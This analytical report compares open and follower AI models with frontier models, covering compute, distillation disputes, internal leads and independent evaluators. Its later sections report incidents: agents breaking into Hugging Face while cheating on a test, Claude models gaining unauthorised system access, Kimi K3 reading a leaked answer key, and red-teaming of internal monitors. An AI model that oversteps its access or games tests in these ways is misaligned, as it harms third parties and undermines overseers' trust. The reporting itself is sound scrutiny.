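AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers the leading models' progress in biology up to October 2025. The models passed the average score of biology PhD holders on open-ended questions in early 2024, and first wrote workable laboratory protocols late that year. In one study, people without a scientific background who used a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol as those who had only the internet.

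The best open models have probably passed the level the leaders had reached in biology by late 2024. To fall short of it today, they would have to be about two years behind, and all the lags measured for them are much shorter. This is an inference from general ability, and it could be wrong for a particular model because a developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data. It also doesn't show how far open models are behind the newest closed models in biology, which may matter more.

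The evidence on autonomous operation is also indirect. AISI uses simplified versions of the steps involved to test whether models could copy themselves to other computers and keep running. The leading models' success rate rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, though AISI saw no sign of models trying to copy themselves without being told to. As with biology, a comparable figure for open models is hard to find.

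The network attacks are the closest substitute, because they require a model to plan and act for a long time without help. GLM-5.2 lagged by nearly seven months on these attacks, compared with four on short tasks. This result and the Kimi K2 model's long lag in METR's tests suggest that followers are further behind in sustained independent work than in single skills. However, the evidence comes from very few models, and Mozilla's shorter estimate is evidence against this pattern.

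## Why smaller developers trail, and whether the gap will last

Smaller developers trail mainly because they have less computing power. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, and Epoch AI finds an even larger difference for OpenAI. Smaller developers can make up for this by using their compute more efficiently, so how long the capability gap lasts depends largely on how much more efficient they can become.

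### What compute buys

AI companies spend only a small part of their compute budgets on final training runs. Most of the money goes to experiments, because a method that improves a small model may do nothing for a large one, so developers have to test it at several sizes. A developer with ten times a rival's compute can test ten times as many ideas, or test the same idea on a much larger model. Smaller developers have to do this work too. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more on experiments than on final training runs.

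The cost of a single model can therefore be misleading. DeepSeek said it spent about $5.6 million training the model that shook stock markets in January 2025, compared with more than $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 (Music Business Worldwide, *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*). DeepSeek's figure covers the final training run but not the research that came before it.

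More money also helps the leading developers hire researchers. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI estimates that the American salaries are about twice DeepSeek's even after adjusting for the lower cost of living in China.

But wealth doesn't explain how the developers behind the leaders rank. Amazon is far richer than Moonshot, yet its Ergo model is about three months behind Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Meta fell almost 19 months behind despite having plenty of chips. A shortage of compute explains well why small developers don't lead, but ample compute doesn't guarantee a leading model.

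### Inventing better methods

A poorer developer could try to find better training methods than the leaders use. It has some reason to take risks, since a failed small training run costs less than a failed huge one. DeepSeek, for example, developed MLA, which reduces the memory a model needs for long texts, and GRPO, a cheaper way to train a model by trial and error.

Epoch AI still expects the leaders to innovate faster. They can run more experiments and hire more of the best researchers. Some inventions also save more compute in larger models, including the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. OpenAI and Google produced most of the major advances, including modern language models and reasoning models. Both companies had a lot of compute, even if these discoveries may not have required much.

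Smaller developers can get closer to the leaders by copying their methods or training on their outputs, but to overtake them they would have to invent methods of their own.

### Copying methods

Methods spread through published papers, gossip and researchers who change jobs. Knowing that something is possible also helps others catch up. In 2021, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months and with little public information about how it worked. The team's system scored about 80% on a standard accuracy measure, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and used roughly half the compute. Similarly, several developers released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1.

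Cloutier and colleagues think this produces a cycle in which a leading developer makes an advance and pulls ahead, then the others work out what it did and close the gap. The first strong open reasoning model started 12 points behind o1-preview, compared with a gap of 36 points at the start of the previous era, though the tests differed.

Copying takes time even when the method is known. A training run might take three months, to use Epoch AI's illustrative figure, and the leaders keep improving in the meantime. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out only 64 days after the Claude model it matched on the Progress Index, so Moonshot had probably started training before that Claude model was released and can't have relied only on copying it.

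The leaders can copy too, since they read the papers of developers who publish their methods. Some researchers have left OpenAI for Mistral, but many others leave universities for the big companies. Copying probably keeps followers from falling years behind, but it seems unlikely to make up for a tenfold difference in compute.

### Training on a leader's outputs

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In the original, stricter sense, the model being trained learns from the probabilities that the stronger model assigns to every possible next token. Outsiders usually see only the finished text, so they collect many answers and train on those. The leading developers distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions.

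DeepSeek showed how well distillation can work when it released R1. It took Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and trained them further on about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens. It then tested them on mathematics problems from AIME and MATH and graduate-level science questions from GPQA.

| Model | Parameters in use | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
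| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Distillation takes very little compute. By the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, one pass through 4 billion tokens takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP for the 32B model, less than a four-thousandth of the compute used to train R1's base model. Most of the compute goes into training the Qwen model in the first place.

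The table also gives a rough idea of whether distillation can close a tenfold gap. Cloutier and colleagues report that Alibaba trained the largest Qwen2.5 model on 18 trillion tokens. If the smaller ones were trained on the same amount, a student with a tenth of the pre-training compute of R1's base model would have about 3 billion parameters. Its scores should fall between those in the last two rows, which would put it close to R1 on MATH but between 34% and 49% on GPQA, where R1 gets 71.5%. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing gets 25%.

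Epoch AI comes to a similar conclusion from patchy evidence. It thinks distillation probably reduces the compute needed for broad abilities several times over, but less than tenfold, and that the savings can be much larger for a narrow skill. Distilled models may also look better on benchmarks than they are in general use. OpenAI's mini models, for example, often do worse at recalling facts, although people preferred GPT-5 to the much cheaper GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time.

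Distillation is also limited because a model usually needs its own trial-and-error training to reason well in many different settings. A follower still has to build the practice tasks and pay for that training. And distillation depends on access, which a leading developer can cut off by keeping its strongest models for itself or selected customers.

### The accusations of 2026

How much followers rely on distillation is in dispute. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude, which Anthropic doesn't sell in China. The company said that it had traced the accounts through technical records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. OpenAI had made similar allegations about DeepSeek and other Chinese companies in a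 memo to Congress that month, according to Liu (2026), in *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?*

Anthropic later gave much larger figures in a June letter to two senators and a September report. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) and The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* describe the letter and the report.

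| Accused company | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | before February 2026 | Anthropic |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | before February 2026 | Anthropic |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | before February 2026 | Anthropic |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | Music Business Worldwide |
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July 2026 | Exame |
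| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July 2026 | The Free Press Journal |
| DeepSeek | over 12 million | 14 days in July 2026 | Exame |

The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping periods, so they shouldn't be added together. Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot had secretly sent Claude nearly 300,000 requests from its own customers, shown the customers Claude's answers as if they were Kimi's, and used the answers for training.

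The accused companies have said little. When it covered the February accusations, TechInformed reported that none of the three companies had responded publicly. Alibaba hadn't answered a request for comment when the Chinese newspaper Global Times published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). In September, Moonshot declined to comment and DeepSeek and Xiaomi didn't respond, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*.

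The Chinese government did respond. On 8 September, American security agencies accused six Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale. China's commerce ministry called this groundless, a double standard and a pretext for monopoly, as The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’* reports. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told Chen and Zhang that distillation is common across the industry and that Anthropic wants to hold China back. (Anthropic later accused SenseTime as well.)

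The charge of a double standard has some merit. Anthropic is defending lawsuits from music publishers, who say it trained Claude on song lyrics without a licence, and it argues that this was fair use. But a double standard would have no bearing on whether distillation happened. It probably did happen on a large scale. Anthropic's account is detailed, and the American agencies make the same basic claim, though outsiders can't check the records behind either.

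How much distillation helped is less clear, because a count of exchanges doesn't measure how much a model improved. Epoch AI uses Nathan Lambert's guess that an average exchange has 10,000 tokens. On that assumption, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to 1.5 billion tokens, less than half of what DeepSeek used to distil R1 into the Qwen models. MiniMax's come to over 100 billion, which could help substantially in post-training. The number of exchanges is also a poor predictor of success. Anthropic attributes more than six times as many exchanges to Alibaba as to Moonshot over the same three months, but Moonshot makes the highest-scoring Chinese model.

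Anthropic goes further and argues that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on American models, and is therefore not evidence that export controls on chips have failed. This may be true, but Anthropic has long supported export controls and competes with the companies it accuses. Showing how much those companies' models depend on Claude would require comparing them with versions trained without its outputs, and nobody has published such a comparison.

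### Catch-up efficiency

All these shortcuts reduce the compute needed to reach a level that some model has already reached. The speed of that fall is called catch-up efficiency. Suppose the compute needed falls by a factor of r every year, and a follower's training run is k times smaller than the leader's original run. The follower can match the original model after

years to match = ln k / ln r

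The estimates of r range from about 3 to 60, and the difference matters a great deal:

| Yearly fall in compute needed (r) | Months to match with a third of the compute | Months to match with a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 12 | 25 |
| 4 times | 10 | 20 |
| 16 times | 5 | 10 |
| 60 times | 3 | 7 |

If the compute needed to match a given model falls threefold each year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would be about two years behind. The best open models are only three to six months behind on general indices. So either the compute needed falls much faster than that, or the followers' training runs aren't much smaller than the ones they are matching. Both may be partly true. A follower's budget grows over time, and the model it has to match is already months old, so that model's training compute can be well below ten times the follower's even if the leaders currently spend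 ten times as much.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* (2026) examines three that seem to agree that efficiency grows 3 or 4 times a year, and finds that they have little in common. In the first, Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed to train a model to a given level halves every eight months, a 2.8-fold efficiency gain each year. The post argues that much of this gain comes from the switch to Transformers. Their advantage over older designs grows with model size, so measured efficiency keeps rising as developers build larger models, even if nobody invents anything new. Excluding the Transformer and a 2022 correction to how developers balance model size and data, the post estimates that core training methods have improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year.

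The second estimate is Dario Amodei's guess of a fourfold gain each year. That would compound to a factor of about 16,000 over seven years, which is implausible according to the post, and Amodei may be counting some gains twice. When a company buys more chips, for instance, the chips often work together less efficiently until engineers restore the lost speed. Counting the new chips as more compute and the repair as a better method would exaggerate the total. The third estimate, from Gundlach and colleagues, concerns the cost of running a model rather than training it.

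The post comes from someone who admits to having no experience training language models, so its exact numbers deserve caution. But its distinction between training and running costs is sound, and so is its point about scale. If the biggest savings come only with large models, they help leading developers more than smaller ones.

Estimates of how fast training requirements fall also depend heavily on the models and dates compared. A hobby project called nanochat matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 for $73, compared with about $43,000 for the original. The cost fell 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5 times a year, and cheaper hardware accounts for a good part of that. DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, matched o1-preview on the Progress Index after 130 days. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of the compute of o1, though its figure for o1 is a guess. At that rate, the compute needed would fall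 more than 600-fold in a year.

The R1 rate is unlikely to last, because reasoning models were new and there was a lot of waste to remove. But the two examples show how estimates can differ so much even when the arithmetic is correct. A high figure is likely when someone compares models a few months apart, picks the most efficient newcomer, and allows every shortcut, including distillation. Allowing every shortcut is reasonable for predicting when a follower will catch up, since followers will use whatever they can. However, the newcomer may match the older model only on popular tests, in which case the real rate is lower.

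### What could change the gap

The strongest reason to expect a wider gap is American companies' spending on data centres. The leading developers will soon have sites that each cost tens of billions of dollars and contain millions of chips, while export controls and a weaker domestic chip industry hold Chinese companies back. Under the catch-up formula, if the compute gap tripled, catching up would take about five months longer if efficiency rises 16-fold a year, and a year longer if it rises 3-fold. Tang Jie, whom Epoch AI describes as Zhipu's chief executive, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be growing.

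Leading developers can also use their best models to speed up their own research, and they have more chips to run them on. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the benefit was perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and that this would probably change within a few years. The gap in capability could then grow even if the gap in compute stayed the same. Withholding the strongest models from sale would add to the lead because followers couldn't train on their outputs. Better detection of this kind of training, called distillation, would also add to the lead. Music Business Worldwide reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have agreed to share information about distillation attempts.

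Other changes would help the followers. Chinese companies can rent chips through cloud services abroad or smuggle them in, and China's own chips may eventually catch up. Distillation may continue despite the leaders' defences. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's alleged distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. If the leaders slowed down, by choice or because they ran out of improvements, everyone else would have time to narrow the gap.

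Epoch AI concludes that the gap between American and Chinese models is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years and is hard to predict after that. The evidence is limited, because Epoch has better data on training runs than on companies' total compute. Still, the conclusion seems reasonable, since export controls change slowly and chip factories take a long time to build. The outlook may be different for developers outside China, such as Mistral, which can buy American chips if it can raise the money.

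### A forecast that failed

Extending a past trend is the easiest way to predict the gap, and the date of one such forecast has already passed. Dborin extended a decline in open models' lag that had begun in the summer of 2024, and projected that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin presented this partly as a joke, and contrasted it with the average lag across 18 benchmarks, which had stayed flat at five months.

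On the predicted date, the best open model was still about three months behind on the Progress Index, by Raschka's measurement. The forecast also failed on the Intelligence Index, which Dborin had used, where Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. Artificial Analysis had changed the tests since June, but no plausible change would account for an 18-point gap.

The flat average was the better guide, though it isn't directly comparable with Raschka's figure, because an average of 18 lags can differ from the lag on one combined index. The date also happened to favor the open models, because Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were only a month old. Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind when its weights came out in July and at least 190 days behind by 3 November, the day before its successor's weights came out. A forecast's apparent error could therefore range from three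 months to six depending on the day it is checked.

There was also reason from the start to doubt that the line would continue to zero. A follower that copies methods and trains on a leader's outputs has less to copy the closer it gets, so the trend should flatten before the lag reaches zero, unless followers begin to out-invent the leaders or the leaders stop improving. Mozilla's trend lines, which would bring open models level in about a year, have the same weakness. In 2027, the best open models are more likely to trail by several months than to have caught up or to trail by years, though a sudden advance like o1 could lengthen the lag for a while.

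## What only the leading developers can see

Published estimates of the capability gap compare released models, but developers use their best models internally before releasing them. The staff of a leading developer may therefore have models further ahead of everyone else's than these estimates suggest. They also know things about released models that customers don't, such as how a model behaved during training.

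### The internal lead

The internal lead is the time between a developer's first internal use of a model and its release. Let I be the date of first internal use, T the release date, and D the date on which a follower releases a model that is just as good. The follower's distance from the leader's own staff is then

D − I = (T − I) + (D − T)

which is the internal lead plus the public lag.

Claude Mythos Preview is a useful example because its main dates are roughly known. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to selected organisations. Buck notes in *How useful is the information you get*, a post on the blog of the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, that Anthropic published the model's test results one month after deploying it internally. That puts its first internal use in early March, the same month METR tested an early version. On 9 June, Anthropic publicly released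 Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class that scaling01 considers about as capable.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since first internal use |
|---|---|---|
| about 7 March | Anthropic starts using Mythos Preview | 0 |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces it and publishes test results | 31 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public | 94 |
| 4 November | Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which beats Fable 5 on the Progress Index | 242 |
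| 1 December | Amazon publishes the weights of Ergo, which is level with Fable 5 | 269 |

Ergo's public lag was 175 days. Adding the 94-day internal lead puts Amazon's release almost nine months behind Anthropic's staff. If the April announcement counts as the release, the internal lead falls to 31 days and the public lag rises to 238, but the total stays the same.

The best open-weight model was about three months behind the frontier in early December. If a leading developer's internal models were one to three months ahead of its released ones, the open-weight model would have been four to six months behind what that developer's staff were using.

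This adjustment is rough because internal leads vary a lot. OpenAI finished pre-training GPT-4 about seven months before its release, and it kept the work behind o1 secret for ten months, according to Buck. Both figures count time before the models were finished and in daily use, so they probably overstate the internal lead. Competition has since pushed companies to release models soon after testing them. Buck expects the staff's advantage to shrink further for now, then grow if one company gets so far ahead that it no longer needs to rush releases.

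A rival's release can also give the public a capability that one developer is withholding. AISI found that Mythos Preview could carry out a complete attack on a simulated network, and The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did slightly better on similar tests. Epoch AI dates GPT-5.5's release to 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. For network attacks, the best model on sale was therefore about seven weeks behind the one Anthropic's staff could use, rather than three months. Mythos Preview kept a clearer lead in developing exploits.

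### Models held back in 2026

Anthropic still restricts its Mythos models, including Mythos 5.2, the less safeguarded version of Fable 5.2. OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra in September. The company planned to give only a small group of testers the model's full cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. In both cases the public can use the model but can't see everything it can do.

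OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October but shelved it because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Customers had GPT-6.2 Astra by early December, so the decision probably delayed the public's access to a model of that class by only weeks.

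On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts without releasing the model that wrote them (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*). Many came with proofs that a computer can check, so mathematicians can verify those results. But the manuscripts are a collection of successes, so they don't show how often the model fails.

Public rankings leave out models like these, so in the autumn of 2026 they understated the leaders' advantage by an amount that nobody outside the companies could calculate.

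### What staff see and customers don't

Employees can watch a model change during training. Buck considers this the most valuable kind of inside information, because it includes the behavioural problems that come up and how the company deals with them. Very little is public, for example, about how the leading companies do character training, which shapes a model's personality and values. Customers get access to the model only after its developer has tried to remove the problems it noticed.

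Employees can also read a model's unfiltered reasoning, the text it writes while working through a problem. Customers often see only a summary. Employees can also use models without the usual safeguards, though OpenAI (2026) lowers these for some outside cybersecurity testers too.

The last major difference is in evidence of what went wrong. When an AI agent misbehaves inside a company, the company has the transcripts, the monitoring data and the people who were there. METR's proposed method for investigating such incidents uses all of these, along with information about the training conditions that may have encouraged the behaviour.

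Buck guesses that joining a leading AI company would help him about as much as knowing now everything he would otherwise learn over the next 2.5 months. The median answer from staff he asked was similar. He already talks to company researchers all the time, so someone without those contacts would presumably gain more. His estimate covers only the value of information, not the benefit of working with a better model.

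The estimate is so low partly because employees mostly learn about their own company and wait like everyone else for news of its competitors. They can also misjudge what their own company has built, as when the reaction to ChatGPT surprised the people who made it. Some employees told Buck that inside information had moderately changed their views on the risk of models acting against their developers' intentions, while others said it had made little difference.

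Staff with access to evidence can still miss a problem or misinterpret it. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood Research later did the same at OpenAI, with similar results. METR (2026) also used non-public material to review the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated AI research, and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. One objection was that Anthropic relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk.

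### What reaches outsiders

Anyone can pay to use a released model and read its system card, which describes the developer's safety tests. A few organisations, such as METR, AISI and CAISI, also test some models before release, and OpenAI has given outside evaluators early versions of its models since GPT-4.

It is hard to know how thorough these tests can be. miclchen lists publicly known access periods in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, but warns that developers often don't disclose how long evaluators had. Evaluators who get a model seven days before launch may not have seven days to test it, and the version they receive may differ from the one the public gets.

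Developers can also refuse outside testing. Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to Financial Times reporting cited in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). AISI did test Mythos 5.2 before its release later that autumn, so the refusal didn't become a lasting policy. Over the summer, Anthropic had also paused outside cybersecurity tests after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* reports that Anthropic announced the tests' return on 31 August.

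Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR unusually deep access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, including access to their most capable internal models and those models' raw reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but METR says they had no editorial control and that, apart from exceptions marked in the public report, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

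The assessment ended on 16 March and METR published the report on 19 May, so the public learned about these internal models at least two months late.

Better access also can't solve the basic problem that it is difficult to make test results informative beyond the specific settings tested. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research described this difficulty in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), and staff inside the companies face it too.

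### The promise of embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same access at his company. By December Anthropic had largely kept the promise with one organisation, and OpenAI had agreed to a more limited trial.

Evaluators' right to publish was an early point of dispute. Two people told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over evaluators' reports (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). Three days later, Anthropic's position seemed to be changing. Anthropic said the account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

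Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had started work. The team's six members have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may remove only a few kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. METR can publicly object to removals it considers excessive without revealing the content, as Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains.

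These terms don't apply to all of Anthropic's evaluators. When UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reported on the scheme, only METR had the highest of three levels of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit at the lowest level, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

Money is another concern. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research*, although companies give it free use of their models. Anthropic pays Accenture, the consulting firm it named as its first embedded evaluator, and the two already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators has argued publicly against combining these roles.

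OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

| Evaluator | Subject of the first assessment | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest trial-and-error training run | METR sets its own priorities, but only within that run |
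| Transluce | the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | what happens inside a model during training | findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Zvi welcomes the assessments but argues that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and can talk only to certain staff. No evaluator has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

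OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October added to the doubts. Two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on sensitive information. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, but embedded evaluation would be less useful if staff believed that talking to evaluators put their jobs at risk, even if they were mistaken.

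Anthropic's arrangement is much closer to what the two chief executives promised. Its terms would matter most if METR reached a conclusion that Anthropic wanted to keep private.

### The Hugging Face incident

The leading developers aren't always the first to see a new danger. Hugging Face hosts models and data for other AI developers but has no frontier model of its own. It was attacked between 11 and 13 July 2026 and disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own AI agents had probably carried it out.

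The agents had broken into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, according to Tom's Guide. METR and Redwood Research investigated, and on 26 August METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. In METR's view, they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

Hugging Face, the victim of a serious AI incident, publicly reported the attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. OpenAI had better models, the transcripts and the monitoring systems, but Hugging Face could see what was happening to its own computers. Organisations that encounter AI systems in the real world can notice harms that the developer has missed, even if their own models are much weaker.

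Hugging Face could detect a break-in, but investigators needed OpenAI's records to explain which agents took part and what they were trying to do. Without those records, they would have had little hope of reconstructing the agents' reasoning.

In August OpenAI said that two of its outside testing partners had found other incidents in which models went beyond the intended limits of a test. Hugging Face may soon have a formal role in such testing, because it is in early discussions with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

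### Old models in academic research

Academic researchers can usually pay to use the newest public models, but many publish results about much older ones. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, programming, education, science and other fields. It used an AI model to extract the details and compared each paper's best model with the highest-scoring one available at the time of testing. The median gap was 10.45 points on the ECI, or about nine months at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year. That is larger than the average gap of 8 points between the best open and closed models in early 2026.

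The size of this gap depends heavily on an assumption about dates. Most papers don't give a testing date, so Gringras and Salahshoor generally assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. For the 746 papers that gave a date and had a model with an ECI score, the median gap was only 3.52 points, or about three months. The smaller gap may be because more careful researchers both report dates and choose better models. But testing in many of the other studies may also have taken place earlier than assumed, when the models were closer to the frontier.

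By the time a paper comes out, its models have fallen further behind the frontier. The average gap between the models in new papers and that month's frontier grew from 7.6 points in April 2023 to 22.5 points in April 2026, or about 19 months of progress at the recent pace.

*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) found a similar delay in medical research, using release dates instead of capability scores. It measured the time from the release of the newest model that a paper names to the paper's publication. The average rose from about four months in early 2023 to 18 months in the second quarter of 2026. The median over the whole period was three months for preprints, which researchers post without waiting for peer review, and 21 months for randomised trials, usually the strongest kind of medical evidence.

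*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) found the same difference between preprints and journals in a much smaller collection of 40 publications. The newest model was a median of 56 days old in preprints and 395 days old in journal articles. The collection isn't a representative sample. Even a new preprint can be out of date, as three that appeared on 15 July 2026 used models between 15 and 24 months old.

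Readers can easily miss how old the evidence is. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that about half of the abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general rather than the models tested. Among the papers on reasoning models that they could examine in full, only 21% said whether reasoning was switched on. A paper can therefore report accurately that an old model failed at a task while giving the false impression that current models would fail too. The audit doesn't show how often this happens, because nobody reran the tests on newer models.

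Slow publication explains only part of the delay. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that 62% of randomised trials had tested a model family that its developer no longer updated, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families still in development, trials were no further behind than other kinds of research, though only 22 trials were in this group. Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest that trials could commit to using the newest model available at registration, or let researchers replace the model during the study.

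## Whether distance from the frontier weakens testimony about risk

A study of an 18-month-old model can mislead people about what current models do. Some people apply the same reasoning to speakers, and discount what anyone who works with weaker models says about AI risk, whether that person is warning or reassuring. The argument has four premises:

1. New risks appear first in the most capable models.
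2. People who work with weaker models don't observe those risks until later.
3. Sound judgement of the risks requires having observed them.
4. The people who observe them first report them fairly.

If all four hold, the staff of leading developers deserve more weight on questions of risk, and the staff of followers deserve less.

The argument treats AI experts as something like eyewitnesses. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001), a philosophy paper on how laypeople can choose between experts who disagree, gives the example of a driver who sits in a parked car with closed eyes and listens to someone describe the passing traffic. The driver then looks up, sees that the speaker is blindfolded, and loses any reason to believe the descriptions. Staff at developers behind the frontier are in a better position than that speaker, because they can see slightly older models and usually also the leaders' released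 models.

### Risks that appear in weaker models

New abilities tend to appear first in the best models. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 for hacking skills in July 2026, it never achieved the most serious outcome on ExploitBench, while the best models did so on about half the tasks. Someone who had worked only with Kimi K3 would have no first-hand experience of that danger.

Other risks depend more on safeguards than on ability. The non-profit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks that could serve good or bad purposes, and GLM-5.2 refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, and the wording of the tasks may explain the difference. Either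 way, people who run GLM-5.2 can watch how a capable model behaves when it will help almost anyone, which Anthropic's staff are less likely to learn from Claude's customers.

The reported escape of Kimi K3 in August 2026 is a less clear case. Frontier Security, an American security company, was testing the model's defensive skills in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running software. According to The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026), the company reported that Kimi K3 found it could reach the internet, downloaded the benchmark's answer key and read the solution instead of solving the task.

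Frontier had built the sandbox with free software from AISI, which disputed Frontier's claim. An AISI representative said that the institute had no part in the test, that Frontier had offered no evidence, and that the problems came from how Frontier had configured the software (Insurance Journal, 2026). The Next Web also attributes the open internet connection to a misconfiguration. "Escape" is therefore too strong a word. If Frontier's account is accurate, Kimi K3 used an internet connection that had been left open to cheat on a test.

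Frontier is the only source for the claim, but on 13 August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cited the escape in a letter to the commerce secretary. The letter leaves out AISI's objection (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026).

Even by Frontier's account, the leading developers saw this kind of behaviour first. In the preceding weeks, OpenAI and Anthropic, along with Meta, had reported that their models had left test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Frontier points out that those models were unreleased or ran with deliberately lowered safeguards, while anyone could download Kimi K3. So new abilities appear first at the frontier, but a tendency to cheat on tests can show up in a follower's model soon afterwards. Weak safeguards may also be easier to study in a follower's model.

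### Testing the leaders' models from outside

People who work for a follower, or for no developer, can still pay to use the leaders' released models. Stanislav Fort works for AISLE, which sells a system for finding and fixing software flaws. His *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports the results of one small test he ran on more than 25 models from every major developer. Some outsiders also see the output of restricted models. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the internet software curl, described the results of a Mythos Preview scan of his code in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), a month before the public could use a model of that class.

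For released models, then, the delay can be zero, though most outsiders still have to wait for internal models.

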